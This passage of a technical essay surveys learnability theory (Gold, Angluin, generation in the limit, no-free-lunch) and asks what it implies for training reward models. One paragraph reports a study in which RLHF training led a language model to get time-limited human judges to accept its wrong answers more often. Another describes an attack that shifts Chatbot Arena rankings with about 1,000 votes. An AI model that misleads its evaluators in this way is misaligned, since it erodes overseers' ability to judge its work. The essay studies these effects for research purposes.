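Gold's own class, the finite sets of positive integers plus the set $\mathbb{N}$ of all of them, shows where the trouble comes from. Take any learner that identifies every finite set from random draws. One can build a distribution that defeats it on $\mathbb{N}$:

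1. If every draw is 1, the learner must come to guess $\{1\}$. Find a step $m_1$ at which it does.
2. Give the number 2 a probability so small that $m_1$ draws will almost certainly miss it. If the draws were only 1s and 2s in these proportions, the learner would have to come to guess $\{1,2\}$. Find a later step $m_2$ at which it does so with probability at least 99%.
3. Give the number 3 a probability so small that $m_2$ draws will almost certainly miss it, find $m_3$, and continue through the integers.

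Every positive integer ends up with some probability, so the target is $\mathbb{N}$. But at step $m_k$ the learner has almost certainly seen nothing above $k$, and it guesses $\{1,\dots,k\}$. If the chance of seeing a larger number by then is at most 1%, the learner is wrong with probability at least 98% at every one of the steps $m_1, m_2, m_3, \dots$

If the learner guesses exactly the numbers it has seen and $m_1$ is 1,000, the number 2 could have a probability of five in a million. The learner would then need about 920,000 draws to be 99% sure of seeing it, and the number 3 would have a probability of about five in a billion. The adversary chooses these probabilities beforehand with this learner in mind, and nobody reacts to the learner once the draws begin.

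Angluin's positive result applies when the distribution comes from a family that the learner can list and whose probabilities it can compute at least approximately. The learner can then identify the target from positive-only data, whether or not the class meets Angluin's tell-tale condition. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) weakens this requirement so that the learner only has to be able to compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each candidate language.

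Suppose that if the target is $\mathbb{N}$, each number $x$ is drawn with probability at least $2^{-(x+1)}$. The learner can start by guessing $\mathbb{N}$ and switch to the set of numbers it has seen whenever a number is missing whose absence from $n$ draws would have a probability below $1/n^2$ under $\mathbb{N}$. If the target is $\{1,\dots,9\}$, the learner never sees 10, which would appear on average at least once in every 2,048 draws if the target were $\mathbb{N}$. It therefore gives up on $\mathbb{N}$ after about 44,000 draws. If the target is $\mathbb{N}$, the learner wrongly drops it only finitely many times. This learner identifies every set in Gold's class with probability 1.

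Assuming that some program can compute the distribution is not enough to guarantee identification by a learner that is also a program. *On the Limits of Language Generation* notes that Angluin's negative result holds even for computable distributions, and the construction above explains why. If the learner is a program, a second program can simulate it, find $m_1, m_2, \dots$, and calculate the probabilities that defeat it. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) claims identification for the entire class of computable distributions, but this can hold only for a learner that no program could implement. Barmpalias (2017), in *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit*, studies a more general version of the problem, in which one draw may depend on earlier ones, and there too no computable learner can handle every computable distribution.

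The learner needs a list of distributions that includes the true one and that somebody could write down before choosing the learner. The distribution built to defeat that learner is then not on the list. This is why Vitányi and Chater restrict their class. Their restriction is stronger than it may look, because somebody has to know that the real source of the data satisfies it.

### Did probability refute Gold?

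Textbooks and papers often cite Horning as the answer to Gold. Gold showed that one cannot learn context-free grammars from positive examples, and Horning showed that one can learn probabilistic ones. Heinz objects that this credits the wrong assumption, the use of probabilities. Gold also had a positive result, without probabilities, for texts generated by a suitable kind of computer program. The learner can go through a list of such programs and guess the first one that reproduces the sequence so far. A wrong program eventually predicts a wrong next item, even if it would produce too broad a set of strings. Gold's and Horning's positive results both assume a restriction on the data. Angluin's first result confirms that randomness without the restriction adds nothing to what can be learned.

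Heinz also doubts that the restriction is realistic. It would mean that every sentence a person hears in a lifetime comes from one unchanging distribution, but what people say depends on much besides grammar. Vitányi and Chater partly meet this objection by allowing each item to depend on earlier ones, but the learner may then find only one of several processes that fit the data. Heinz also points out that the learners in the general positive results are too slow to be practical, because they work through a list of all possible grammars.

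I'd be wrong to read any of this as a defence of innate grammar.

 Heinz's conclusion is only that feasible learning needs a restricted and structured set of candidates, and such structure can come from many places.

### How fast, when it is possible at all

Angluin's results settle whether a learner gets there, not how quickly. *On the Limits of Language Generation* adds learning curves. The error after $n$ random draws is the probability that the learner names a wrong language, and the constants in the curve may depend on the distribution, as in the universal rates of Bousquet and colleagues. Leaving aside trivial classes, in which a single example gives the target away, there are only these cases:

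| Random data | Class of candidates | Best possible error curve |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | Every candidate has a tell-tale | Almost $e^{-n}$ |
| Positive-only | Some candidate has none | None: for every learner, some fixed distribution keeps the error from going to zero |
| Labelled | Any countable class | $e^{-n}$ |

"Almost" means that the learner can achieve $e^{-g(n)}$ for any $g$ that grows more slowly than $n$, such as $n/\log n$.

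Voting produces these fast curves. If a learner succeeds on every text, then for any given distribution there is some number of draws $t^*$ after which it is right with probability at least 6/7. The voting method splits the data into batches of $t^*$ draws, runs a fresh copy of the learner on each, and chooses the language that at least 5/7 of the copies output. As the number of batches grows, the chance that too few copies are right shrinks exponentially. Because $t^*$ is unknown, the method uses batches that grow slowly with $n$, which slows it slightly. With labelled data, the learner can avoid this slowdown by checking its guesses and estimating a good batch size.

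Majority voting also rules out anything between fast learning and no learning. If a learner were wrong 40% of the time on every distribution, a majority vote over 1,001 independent copies would be wrong less than once in 100 million times, and more copies would reduce the error further. The combined learner would then identify the class, which contradicts Angluin's theorem. Karbasi and colleagues rely on similar techniques when they say that their results about hallucination detectors also hold for random data.

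Replacing adversarial data with random data does not by itself remove Gold's impossibility. The silence argument is still right that this impossibility does not transfer directly to reward models, but that is because preference data include rejected responses, not because they are random.

The exponential rate in the last row of the table is also less reassuring than it looks, because it does not give the error for any particular dataset. Suppose the two candidates are "every response is acceptable" and "every response except $z$ is acceptable", and $z$ appears with probability $q$. A learner assumes the first until it sees $z$ labelled as bad. If the second is true, the probability that the learner is still wrong after $n$ examples is $(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$, which falls exponentially for every $q$. If $q$ is one in 1,000, that probability is about 0.005% after 10,000 examples. If $q$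 is one in ten million, it is still about 90% after a million examples. The theorem covers both cases, and the developer does not know $q$.

The same row requires every string to have some chance of appearing and every label to be correct. A language model that samples without cutting off unlikely tokens gives every string of bounded length some chance, so preference data can come close to meeting the first condition in theory. But if each token of a particular 1,000-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-301}$. The curve for a rule that depends on that one response would be exponential but of no practical use.

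### Benign inputs and benign targets

A neural network can fail to learn from randomly drawn, correctly labeled data, because its training method may not find the pattern in the data. Most hardness results for training networks allow any input distribution. In 2018 Ohad Shamir gave evidence that training can still fail when only the distribution or only the target function is assumed to be well-behaved.

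Parity is an older example of how learning can fail on benign inputs. Each input is 100 fair coin flips, and few input distributions are as well behaved. The label depends on whether the number of heads in a secret subset of the flips is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, a standard algebraic method, can find the subset from about 107 examples with probability above 99%.

Networks learn by following the gradient, the direction that most reduces the average error. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, and their labels are uncorrelated under fair coin flips. For any one parameter of the network, the squared gradient signals from the different subsets therefore add up to a fixed total. A typical subset's share is $2^{-100}$, so its signal is about $10^{-15}$ of the normal size. Averaging over $m$ examples leaves random noise of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so detecting the signal would take around $10^{30}$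 examples. Shamir proved a similar result for smooth inputs, where the target is a periodic function of a weighted sum of the inputs.

The other half concerns benign targets, meaning networks whose first-layer weights are well behaved. The first layer takes weighted sums of the inputs, and an awkward input distribution can stretch and mix those inputs. For a learner unaffected by such re-encoding, the task can then be the same as learning a network with badly behaved weights, so it is hard whenever learning that network is hard.

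Human approval doesn't look much like a parity function, and prompts don't look like random bits. But an optimist about reward models still has to argue that human preferences, on these prompts, suit the way the network learns. It isn't enough to argue that the prompts are ordinary or that the preferences are simple.

### How benign are preference data?

Horning's learner could treat a missing sentence as evidence because speakers produce sentences from the grammar it is trying to learn. By contrast, in the standard set-up for preference data described in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026), both responses to a prompt are independent draws from a language model, typically the one that developers are about to align. If a kind of response is missing, it is because the model rarely writes it, so its absence is not evidence of whether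 people would approve of it.

Random sampling from a model can leave large gaps in the preference data. Suppose the model recommends a dangerous dose in one response out of 10,000. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain about 20 such responses, nearly all of them paired with a safe one. The expected number of pairs with two dangerous responses is 0.001. The reward model may learn to score dangerous doses below safe ones, but its ranking of two dangerous doses would be a guess.

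Developers can reuse comparisons from an old model for a new one by reweighting them, as Xia and colleagues do. For each response in a pair, they divide the new model's probability of writing it by the old model's, then multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight. If a style of answer made up 1% of the old model's responses and makes up 10% of the new one's, a pair in which both answers have that style gets a weight of roughly 100. About one in 10,000 old pairs would be like this, so a single annotator's choice would have to represent 1% of the new model's pairs. Reweighting can't help if the old model never wrote such answers.

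Increasingly, the annotator is a language model too. Xia and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models like themselves. They warn that adding a few human labels does not generally correct these biases. If people would choose an answer 40% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 70% of the time, then in a dataset with 1,000 human labels and 99,000 AI labels, it is chosen 69.7% of the time. They propose having the judge label the pairs that humans have already labelled, measuring the average difference in training loss between the two sets of labels, and subtracting it. This works to the extent that the human labels are right.

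Human labels can go wrong because the annotator sees only part of what matters. Someone comparing two programs, for example, may see their output but not an error that one of them suppresses. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others, people had a few minutes to judge whether a language model's answers were correct. After the model was trained with RLHF, they accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks. Nobody had told the model to mislead them. If a developer collects the next round of comparisons from such a model, the responses are no longer a random sample, because earlier training has selected them for looking right to this kind of annotator.

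Vitányi and Chater's theorem does not help here, because even the exact distribution behind the data only describes how often people pick each answer given what they can see.

Annotators paid per comparison also earn more by not reading the answers. Suppose careful annotators choose a short, accurate answer over a long, vague one 80% of the time, while hurried ones always choose the longer. If 30% of annotators are hurried, the accurate answer wins only 56% of the time, and the gap between the two answers' fitted scores falls from 1.39 to 0.24. If more than 37.5% are hurried, the long answer gets the higher score. The hurried annotators don't intend to harm the reward model, and a developer can catch some of them with test questions whose answers are known.

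Other people do have a reason to distort the data. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots, and companies care about their place in its rankings. In 2025 Yangsibo Huang and others showed that an attacker could identify with more than 95% accuracy which chatbot had written an answer, and that roughly 1,000 votes were enough to change the rankings in an offline simulation of the site. Much like Gold's adversary, such an attacker picks examples for their effect on the result, but controls only a small share of the votes. Developers who train reward models on open votes of this kind cannot simply assume there is no adversary.

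## Approximate targets in place of exact ones

Gold's learner has to end up with exactly the right set, and no developer needs that much from a reward model. The silence argument infers that Gold's theorem is irrelevant. Whether it is depends on what one asks for instead, and there are at least four options:

- For each response, the learner is right about it from some step onward, but the step may differ from one response to the next.
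- The learner is right about most responses, counting each by how often it comes up.
- The learner can produce one good response when asked.
- The learner ranks the responses in front of it well enough to pick a good one.

### A learner that only remembers

A memorising learner approves a response if it has already appeared among the examples and rejects everything else. When it receives positive-only data from any target $K$, each response in $K$ appears at some step, and the memoriser approves it from then on. Responses outside $K$ never appear, so the memoriser always rejects them. It is therefore eventually right about each response, whatever order the adversary chooses.

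This works for every set of strings there is, a class so large that no learner can identify all its members even from labelled data. The memoriser succeeds because the standard reverses two quantifiers. Write $A_t(w)$ for the learner's verdict on response $w$ at step $t$, and $K(w)$ for the correct one:

- Memoriser: for every $w$ there is a step $t^*$ such that $A_t(w) = K(w)$ for all $t \ge t^*$.
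- Gold: there is a step $t^*$ such that $A_t(w) = K(w)$ for every $w$ and all $t \ge t^*$.

Gold's impossibility therefore depends on requiring the learner to be right about all responses at once. Dropping that requirement gives little reason for optimism, because the memoriser still never generalises. If the target is the multiples of 6, then after a million examples it rejects every multiple it has not seen, and there are infinitely many of those. A reward model like this would reject nearly everything a policy writes, since long responses almost never repeat word for word.

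### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Being right on most responses is a more serious goal, and two theorems about it seem to contradict each other. The negative one is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which treats a language model as a computable function from inputs to outputs, and truth as a function $f$ that gives the one correct output for each input. A hallucination is any output that differs from the one $f$ gives.

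Take any list of language models that a program could print out, such as all those that run in polynomial time. Xu and colleagues prove that there is a computable $f$ on which every model in the list, at every stage of its training, errs on infinitely many inputs. The proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. Put all the models at all their stages of training into one sequence $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and all inputs into another, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$
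2. Let $f(s_0)$ be any string other than $h_0(s_0)$.
3. Let $f(s_1)$ be any string other than $h_0(s_1)$ and $h_1(s_1)$, and continue in this way, so that $f(s_i)$ differs from what each of $h_0, \dots, h_i$ outputs on $s_i$.
4. Then $h_k$ is wrong on $s_k$, $s_{k+1}$ and every later input.

More training data cannot help, because the later stages of training are already in the sequence. But the "truth" here is defined to differ from the models' answers, so if $s_5$ asks for the capital of Australia and one of the first six models answers "Canberra", then "Canberra" counts as wrong. The theorem shows that no model on the list can compute every computable function, which is a limit on general problem solvers, but it doesn't show that any model must be wrong about geography.

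The argument also covers a reward model, which only has to predict which of two responses people prefer, though the preferences it constructs are equally strange. With two possible answers, $f$ cannot differ from six models on the same input unless they all agree. One can instead reserve a separate infinite set of inputs for each model and make $f$ differ from that model on those inputs.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the negative theorem and even strengthen it. They allow each input a set of acceptable answers, and they prove both of the following:

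- There is a truth on which every language model that a computer can run errs on infinitely many inputs, although each input has an acceptable answer.
- There is a training method that, for every truth and every distribution of inputs, makes the probability of an error on a fresh input as small as one likes, given enough examples.

In the negative result, every program fails on the same target. Such results more often show only that each program fails on some target, which may differ from program to program. No program can succeed by always outputting the shared target, because that target is not computable.

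The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose the number $i$ comes up with probability $2^{-i}$, for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ The numbers from 21 upward form an infinite set, but together they come up only about once in a million draws. In the same way, a language model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs that people rarely type.

### How many examples the positive theorem needs

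The training method in the positive theorem is again the memoriser. It stores each training question and the answer given with it, and returns an empty string for any other question. Once it has stored nearly all the questions that people are likely to ask, its probability of error is small.

Suzuki and colleagues assume that the training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the test questions, and that every stored answer is acceptable. They note that it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. To say in advance how many examples are enough, they also need to know something about length. Let $F(n)$ be a share of questions that is guaranteed to have at most $n$ characters, and let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of different characters. To get the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, one picks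 a length $n$ for which $1-F(n)$ is less than half of both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The sufficient number of examples is then

$$m = \frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{1-F(n)}\,\ln\frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{2\,(1-F(n))}.$$

Suppose questions use 26 letters and a space, 96% of them have at most 20 characters, and an error of 10% is acceptable with 90% confidence. The formula then gives about $2\times 10^{33}$ examples, even though these questions are very short ("What is language?" has 17 characters). For inputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of examples has more than 5,000 digits.

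A cleverer method would still need exponentially many examples. Suppose a fifth of the questions are random strings of exactly 20 characters, which the guarantee might allow. There are about $4\times 10^{28}$ such strings. Since the theorem allows any ground truth, the answers to different strings can be unrelated, as in the proof of the VC bound, and no method can predict the answers it has not seen. Reducing the error from 20% to 10% therefore requires seeing half of the strings, which takes more than $10^{29}$ examples.

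If nothing is known about length, no number of examples fixed in advance is enough. For any method and any sample size, there is a true function and a distribution for which the expected error is at least one half. For any one distribution, the memoriser's error goes to zero as examples accumulate, but nobody can say how quickly. This is the gap between PAC and universal guarantees in another setting.

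The positive theorem shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain why a chatbot gets 5% of ordinary questions wrong, and that one should look for the cause in its data or training method. But the theorem offers very little practical reassurance, because its guarantee starts at a sample size that nobody will ever reach. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the memoriser either. They conclude that proofs of success with realistic amounts of data will need assumptions about what natural language is like.

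They also argue that engineers already ignore errors of tiny probability, citing Claude Shannon's source coding theorem. For a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, a 558-bit code can give a separate label to every sequence of 1,000 flips with at most 130 heads. The code leaves out almost all of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, but those come up only about once in 1,000 tries.

The comparison is fair for a chatbot that answers ordinary questions. It is weaker for a reward model, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas coin flips do not favour the sequences that have no label. A reward model with a small average error can therefore still lead to a large loss of true reward.

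### Producing one good answer

A chatbot has to write one response, not judge every possible response. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define generation in the limit to reflect this. As in Gold's set-up, the adversary presents examples from an infinite target $K$, which is one of a list of candidates. After each example, the learner outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some step onward, every string it outputs belongs to $K$ and has not yet appeared among the examples.

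The two candidates "all strings" and "strings of even length" show how much easier this is. A learner that outputs a new string of even length each time is never wrong, even if it never identifies the target.

Arithmetic progressions give a less trivial case. Suppose the candidates are all the progressions of integers that either rise forever from some starting number or extend forever in both directions. No learner can identify these from positive-only data, because it can't tell whether the numbers continue below the lowest one it has seen. But if it has seen 10 and 16, the step must divide 6, so 22, 28, 34 and so on must all be in the target, and the learner can keep generating correct numbers forever from just those two examples.

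Sometimes the learner can't be certain of any unseen string. Suppose each candidate is an upward progression plus any finite set of stray numbers. After seeing 10 and 16, the learner can't be sure of 22, because both numbers might be strays. It can still succeed by always taking the two largest numbers so far, $i < j$, and outputting $j + (j-i)$. Because there are only finitely many strays, from some point on the two largest numbers both come from the progression.

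Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method works for every countable list of infinite candidates:

1. At step $t$, take the first $t$ candidates and drop any that lack an example seen so far.
2. Call a remaining candidate critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list.
3. Output the first unseen member of the last critical candidate.

Suppose $K$ is the $z$-th candidate on the list. If an earlier candidate lacks some member of $K$, the learner drops it when that member appears. After finitely many steps, every remaining earlier candidate contains $K$, which makes $K$ critical. Each critical candidate is contained in the ones before it, so the last one is either $K$ or a subset of $K$, and the learner can safely output any of its members without knowing which critical candidate is $K$.

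The learner may lose breadth as it moves down the list, generating from subsets that cover less and less of the target. *On the Limits of Language Generation* gives the extreme case of a model that never hallucinates because its only output is "I am a language model". The paper shows that if the generator need not cover the target, some generator succeeds on every countable list from random draws, with an error that falls exponentially.

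Gold's impossibility result applies again when a generator must cover nearly all of $K$. Suppose the generator must output only members of $K$, miss at most finitely many of them, and eventually settle on a fixed set of outputs. If a program can check whether the generator can produce a given output, then the generator can succeed only on classes that a learner could identify, so under these conditions the approximate goal is no easier than the exact one.

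### Learning from correct answers

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can mostly choose what to talk about, but a chatbot has to answer the question it gets. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this second setting in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Each training example pairs a prompt with one correct answer, though there may be millions, and the learner must give some correct answer to new prompts. They assume that the true reward function, which marks answers as correct or not, belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal{R}$, but they assume nothing about how the demonstrator picks among correct answers. For example, it is easier to describe what makes a proof valid than how particular students write proofs.

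Developers usually train on demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail with only two candidate rewards. Every prompt has two possible answers, 0 and 1:

| Candidate reward | Correct answers to every prompt |
|---|---|
| $r_0$ | 0 only |
| $r_{01}$ | 0 and 1 |

Suppose $r_0$ is the true reward. Every demonstration then answers 0, which both candidates allow. Let the learner maximise likelihood over all policies that give only correct answers under one of the two rewards. It must answer 0 on prompts in the dataset, but its answers on new prompts don't affect the likelihood, so there it may follow $r_{01}$ and answer 1. If test prompts are almost never in the dataset, the learner can be wrong nearly all the time, however many demonstrations it has seen.

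This failure depends on a tie, and a real network trained on nothing but 0s would probably keep answering 0 because of its inductive bias. But learning can also fail without a tie. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers. A false reward counts answer A and 99 others as correct, while the true reward counts A and the remaining 100. The demonstrator always gives A. If the learner can only answer evenly over one set or evenly over the other, A has probability 1/100 under the false reward and 1/101 under the true one. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward, and the learner is right 1% of the time.

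In both examples the safe answer is the one that every surviving candidate approves. A simple majority vote among the candidates that fit the data finds it, but in other cases the vote can make a number of mistakes proportional to the size of $\mathcal{R}$. With a million candidates that could be almost 500,000. Joshi and colleagues fix this with weights:

1. Give every candidate reward a weight of 1.
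2. For each prompt, give the answer whose approving candidates have the largest total weight.
3. When the demonstration arrives, set the weight of every candidate that rejects it to 0.
4. Double the weight of every candidate that approves the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner never receives feedback on whether its answer was correct. In case the answer was wrong, the learner puts more weight on the candidates under which it would be incorrect.

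The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstration did. So step 4 never adds more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never rises above its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true reward never loses its weight, because it approves every demonstration, and its weight doubles at each real mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed $|\mathcal{R}|$. Hence $M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|$, or at most 19 mistakes with a million candidates.

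This bound holds even if an adversary picks every prompt and every correct demonstration. To get a policy for new prompts, the learner goes through the dataset once, keeps the policy it had at each step, and answers each new prompt with one of these policies at random. It needs on the order of $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations for an error of at most $\varepsilon$. With the paper's constants, about 2,850 demonstrations are enough for a million candidates, 90% correct answers and 99% confidence.

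For this goal, the prompts must now be independent draws, but the demonstrations can still be any correct answers, even ones an adversary chooses after seeing all the earlier ones. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the learner can only aim to do about as well as the demonstrator, and the number of demonstrations needed rises to order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case.

The result is somewhat less encouraging for large models. If the candidates are all settings of 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the same formula gives a requirement of about 14 trillion demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues also point out that a direct implementation must store a weight for each candidate, so its running time is exponential in the number of parameters. They hope for practical approximations but do not offer any.

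### Counting mistakes

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, apply these weights to generation in the limit. They count all the mistakes a generator makes, which can be a far smaller number than the step of its last mistake, the measure used in earlier work. Suppose two candidate languages have exactly a million strings in common, and the adversary presents those first. The learner can safely output shared strings until none are left. Then it has to guess, and the adversary can make the guess wrong, so its only mistake comes at step 1,000,001.

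For a finite list of $N$ candidates, the weighted learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, and for some lists no learner can guarantee fewer. Its guarantee on when the last mistake occurs is also the best possible. For an infinite list, the learner starts candidate $i$ with weight $1/i^2$ and doubles the number of candidates it considers at each step. If the target is candidate $i$, it makes at most about $3\log_2 i + 0.7$ mistakes, which is 30 for the thousandth candidate.

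With infinite lists, there is a trade-off between the total number of mistakes and the time of the last one. On some lists, any learner that matches the best earlier guarantees on the time of the last mistake must make about $i$ mistakes when the target is candidate $i$, so roughly 1,000 for candidate 1,000 instead of 30. A learner that keeps the total low may have to make some of its mistakes very late. Since nobody tells the learner when it is wrong, a developer could not conclude from a long stretch without apparent mistakes that the mistakes are over. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow the adversary to present some wrong strings, and their bounds then grow with the number of wrong strings.

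### Choosing from what is on offer

Ranking well enough to choose is closest to what developers do with a reward model. They might sample ten responses to a prompt, score them and keep the best. The weights of Joshi and colleagues fit this use with a small change. Suppose each prompt comes with a list of responses, and the dataset records one acceptable response from each list. If the learner must also answer from the list, the proof still holds, because it requires only that the learner's answer have at least as much weight as the recorded one. A learner can therefore learn to choose well from such lists with at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes.

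The condition is that people always pick acceptable responses. It fails in the comparison of "Sydney" with "Vienna", where the recorded choice is wrong, so the learner would set the weight of the true reward to 0.

Good choices also do not follow from good average ranking. Take ten responses with a clear true order, which gives 45 pairs:

| Reward model's error | Pairs ranked correctly | Response chosen |
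|---|---|---|
| Puts the worst response first, the rest in order | 36 of 45 (80%) | The worst |
| Reverses the bottom five | 35 of 45 (78%) | The best |

The model with the higher pairwise accuracy makes the worst possible choice every time. The quality of the choice depends on whether any response gets a score far above what it deserves. If every score on the list is within $e$ of the true quality, apart from a constant they all share, then the chosen response is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. A single large error anywhere on the list breaks this assumption.

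### Recognition or generation

The theorems about generation are good news for policies, but a reward model has to score whatever it is given. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner succeeds by staying in a safe part of the target, and Joshi and colleagues' learner succeeds by giving the answer that the surviving candidates can agree on. In the two-reward example, it always answers 0 and never learns whether 1 is also correct, whereas a reward model that receives the answer 1 has to score it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that recovering a good reward model from demonstrations may be impossible without other kinds of feedback.

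That argument supports holding reward models to the stricter standard. Karbasi and colleagues' proof that detecting errors from true statements alone is as hard as identification also supports this.

The case against applying these theorems to reward models starts from the purpose of the scores, which is mostly to train a policy that writes good responses. If a reward model gives a low score to an unusual but excellent poem, the policy writes a different poem and little is lost. If it gives a high score to a dangerous dose, the policy may learn to recommend that dose. The second error is much more harmful, but identification requires avoiding both. Reward models also learn from rejected responses, whereas the strictest results assume the learner has no such examples.

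If a recogniser only has to avoid the more serious error, approving bad responses, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof supplies one. It approves exactly the members of the last critical candidate. From some step onward, that candidate lies inside $K$, so the recogniser approves no bad responses and still approves infinitely many good ones that it has not seen. This works from positive-only data for every countable list of infinite candidates, including those that Gold proved no learner can identify. So Gold's impossibility result does not automatically extend to recognisers. It does extend to a recogniser that must also approve nearly every good response, because a recogniser that settled on such a set could serve as the generator that *On the Limits of Language Generation* rules out.

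Full identification is too strict a standard for training a chatbot. It is fairer to require that no bad response the policy might write outscores the good ones available for the same prompt. Meeting this requirement is still harder than generation, because the policy determines which responses the reward model has to score, and because a recogniser that accepts infinitely many responses might accept none for a particular prompt.

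Other uses still require the stricter standard. Suppose a school uses the same reward model to mark essays. A student whose unusual but excellent essay gets a low mark can't just submit a more ordinary one, so the model must be right about good essays as well as bad ones.

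## Inductive bias and what pretraining supplies

Even with random data and an approximate target, a reward model has to generalize to responses unlike any in its dataset. The silence argument relies on the claim that it will generalize well because the network has already trained on a vast amount of human writing. Skeptics often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to show that no method of generalizing is better than another.

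### Why all learners tie on average

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give two versions. The better-known one, from the 1990s, is due to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer. Let $X$ be a finite set of inputs, and let the target $f$ be any of the $2^{|X|}$ ways of labelling them 0 or 1. A learner $A$ sees the correct labels on a training set $S$ and predicts the labels of the remaining inputs $T$. Then for every learner and every $S$ that leaves something out,

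$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}}\sum_{f}\;\frac{\big|\{x\in T : A \text{ predicts } f(x)\}\big|}{|T|} \;=\; \frac12 .$$

A learner is given the labels of three comparisons, a, b and c, and must predict the label of a fourth, d. Each comparison is between a long and a short response, and the label is 1 if people prefer the long one. A "majority" learner predicts whichever label it has seen more often, and a "contrarian" learner predicts the other one.

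| Labels of a, b, c | Targets left | Majority is right on | Contrarian is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 1111, 1110 | 1111 | 1110 |
| 1 1 0 | 1101, 1100 | 1101 | 1100 |
| 1 0 0 | 1001, 1000 | 1000 | 1001 |
| 0 0 0 | 0001, 0000 | 0000 | 0001 |

The other four patterns, such as 1 0 1, work the same way. Each learner is right on 8 of the 16 targets. No learner can do better, because for each pattern, any prediction for d is right on exactly one of the two remaining targets.

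The tie depends on giving all 16 targets equal weight. If the two constant targets, 1111 and 0000, each have a probability of 45% and the other 14 share the remaining 10%, the majority learner is right 94% of the time and the contrarian 6%.

The second version, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, considers the worst case instead of averaging over targets. For any learner whose training set is at most half the size of $X$, there is a distribution on which that learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, while another learner is always right. As in the PAC lower bound, an adversary chooses the distribution after seeing the learner, so the theorem doesn't show that people's preferences follow such a distribution.

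### Real labels are not coin flips

Giving every target equal weight amounts to assuming that each label is a separate coin flip. Goldblum and colleagues object that real data look nothing like this, and they make the point precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A one-line program can print a million 1s, but printing a particular sequence of a million coin flips almost always takes a program about as long as the sequence itself. At most one such sequence in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits.

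Goldblum and colleagues prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier fits them noticeably better than guessing unless its description is about as long as the dataset. A classifier that fits well and has a short description is therefore evidence that the labels are not random. They found such classifiers for two standard photo datasets and for most of the tabular datasets they tried.

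A learner can exploit this structure only if its own guesses lean towards simple functions too. Several of their experiments suggest that neural networks do lean that way:

- They rearranged spreadsheet data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. Neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other, yet the networks predicted well, and a bound based only on how far the trained network compresses nearly matched the measured error.
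- They measured the probabilities that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, assigned to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more.
- GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had never seen any text, also produced simple repeating sequences far more often than coin flips would.

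These results show that the lean exists, but not that it causes good predictions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by changing the lean. Their targets were yes-or-no functions of seven bits, which gives 128 possible inputs and about $3\times10^{38}$ functions. They trained networks on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance.

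In the type of network tested, starting with more widely spread random weights weakens the preference for simple functions. On simple targets, networks with the weaker preference made significantly more errors than those with the stronger one, although both fitted the training data perfectly. On very complex targets, both did badly. The wider spread of starting weights also raised the error on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs.

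The preference for simple functions must be strong because there are so many more complex ones. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If a network with random weights produces each one with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and simple functions as a group get as much weight as complex ones. If the probability were proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$ instead, functions of complexity 100 would together get about 65,000 times the weight of those of complexity 20. In Mingard and colleagues' weaker networks, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than an average function, but this preference was not strong enough.

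### A bound that charges only for the function found

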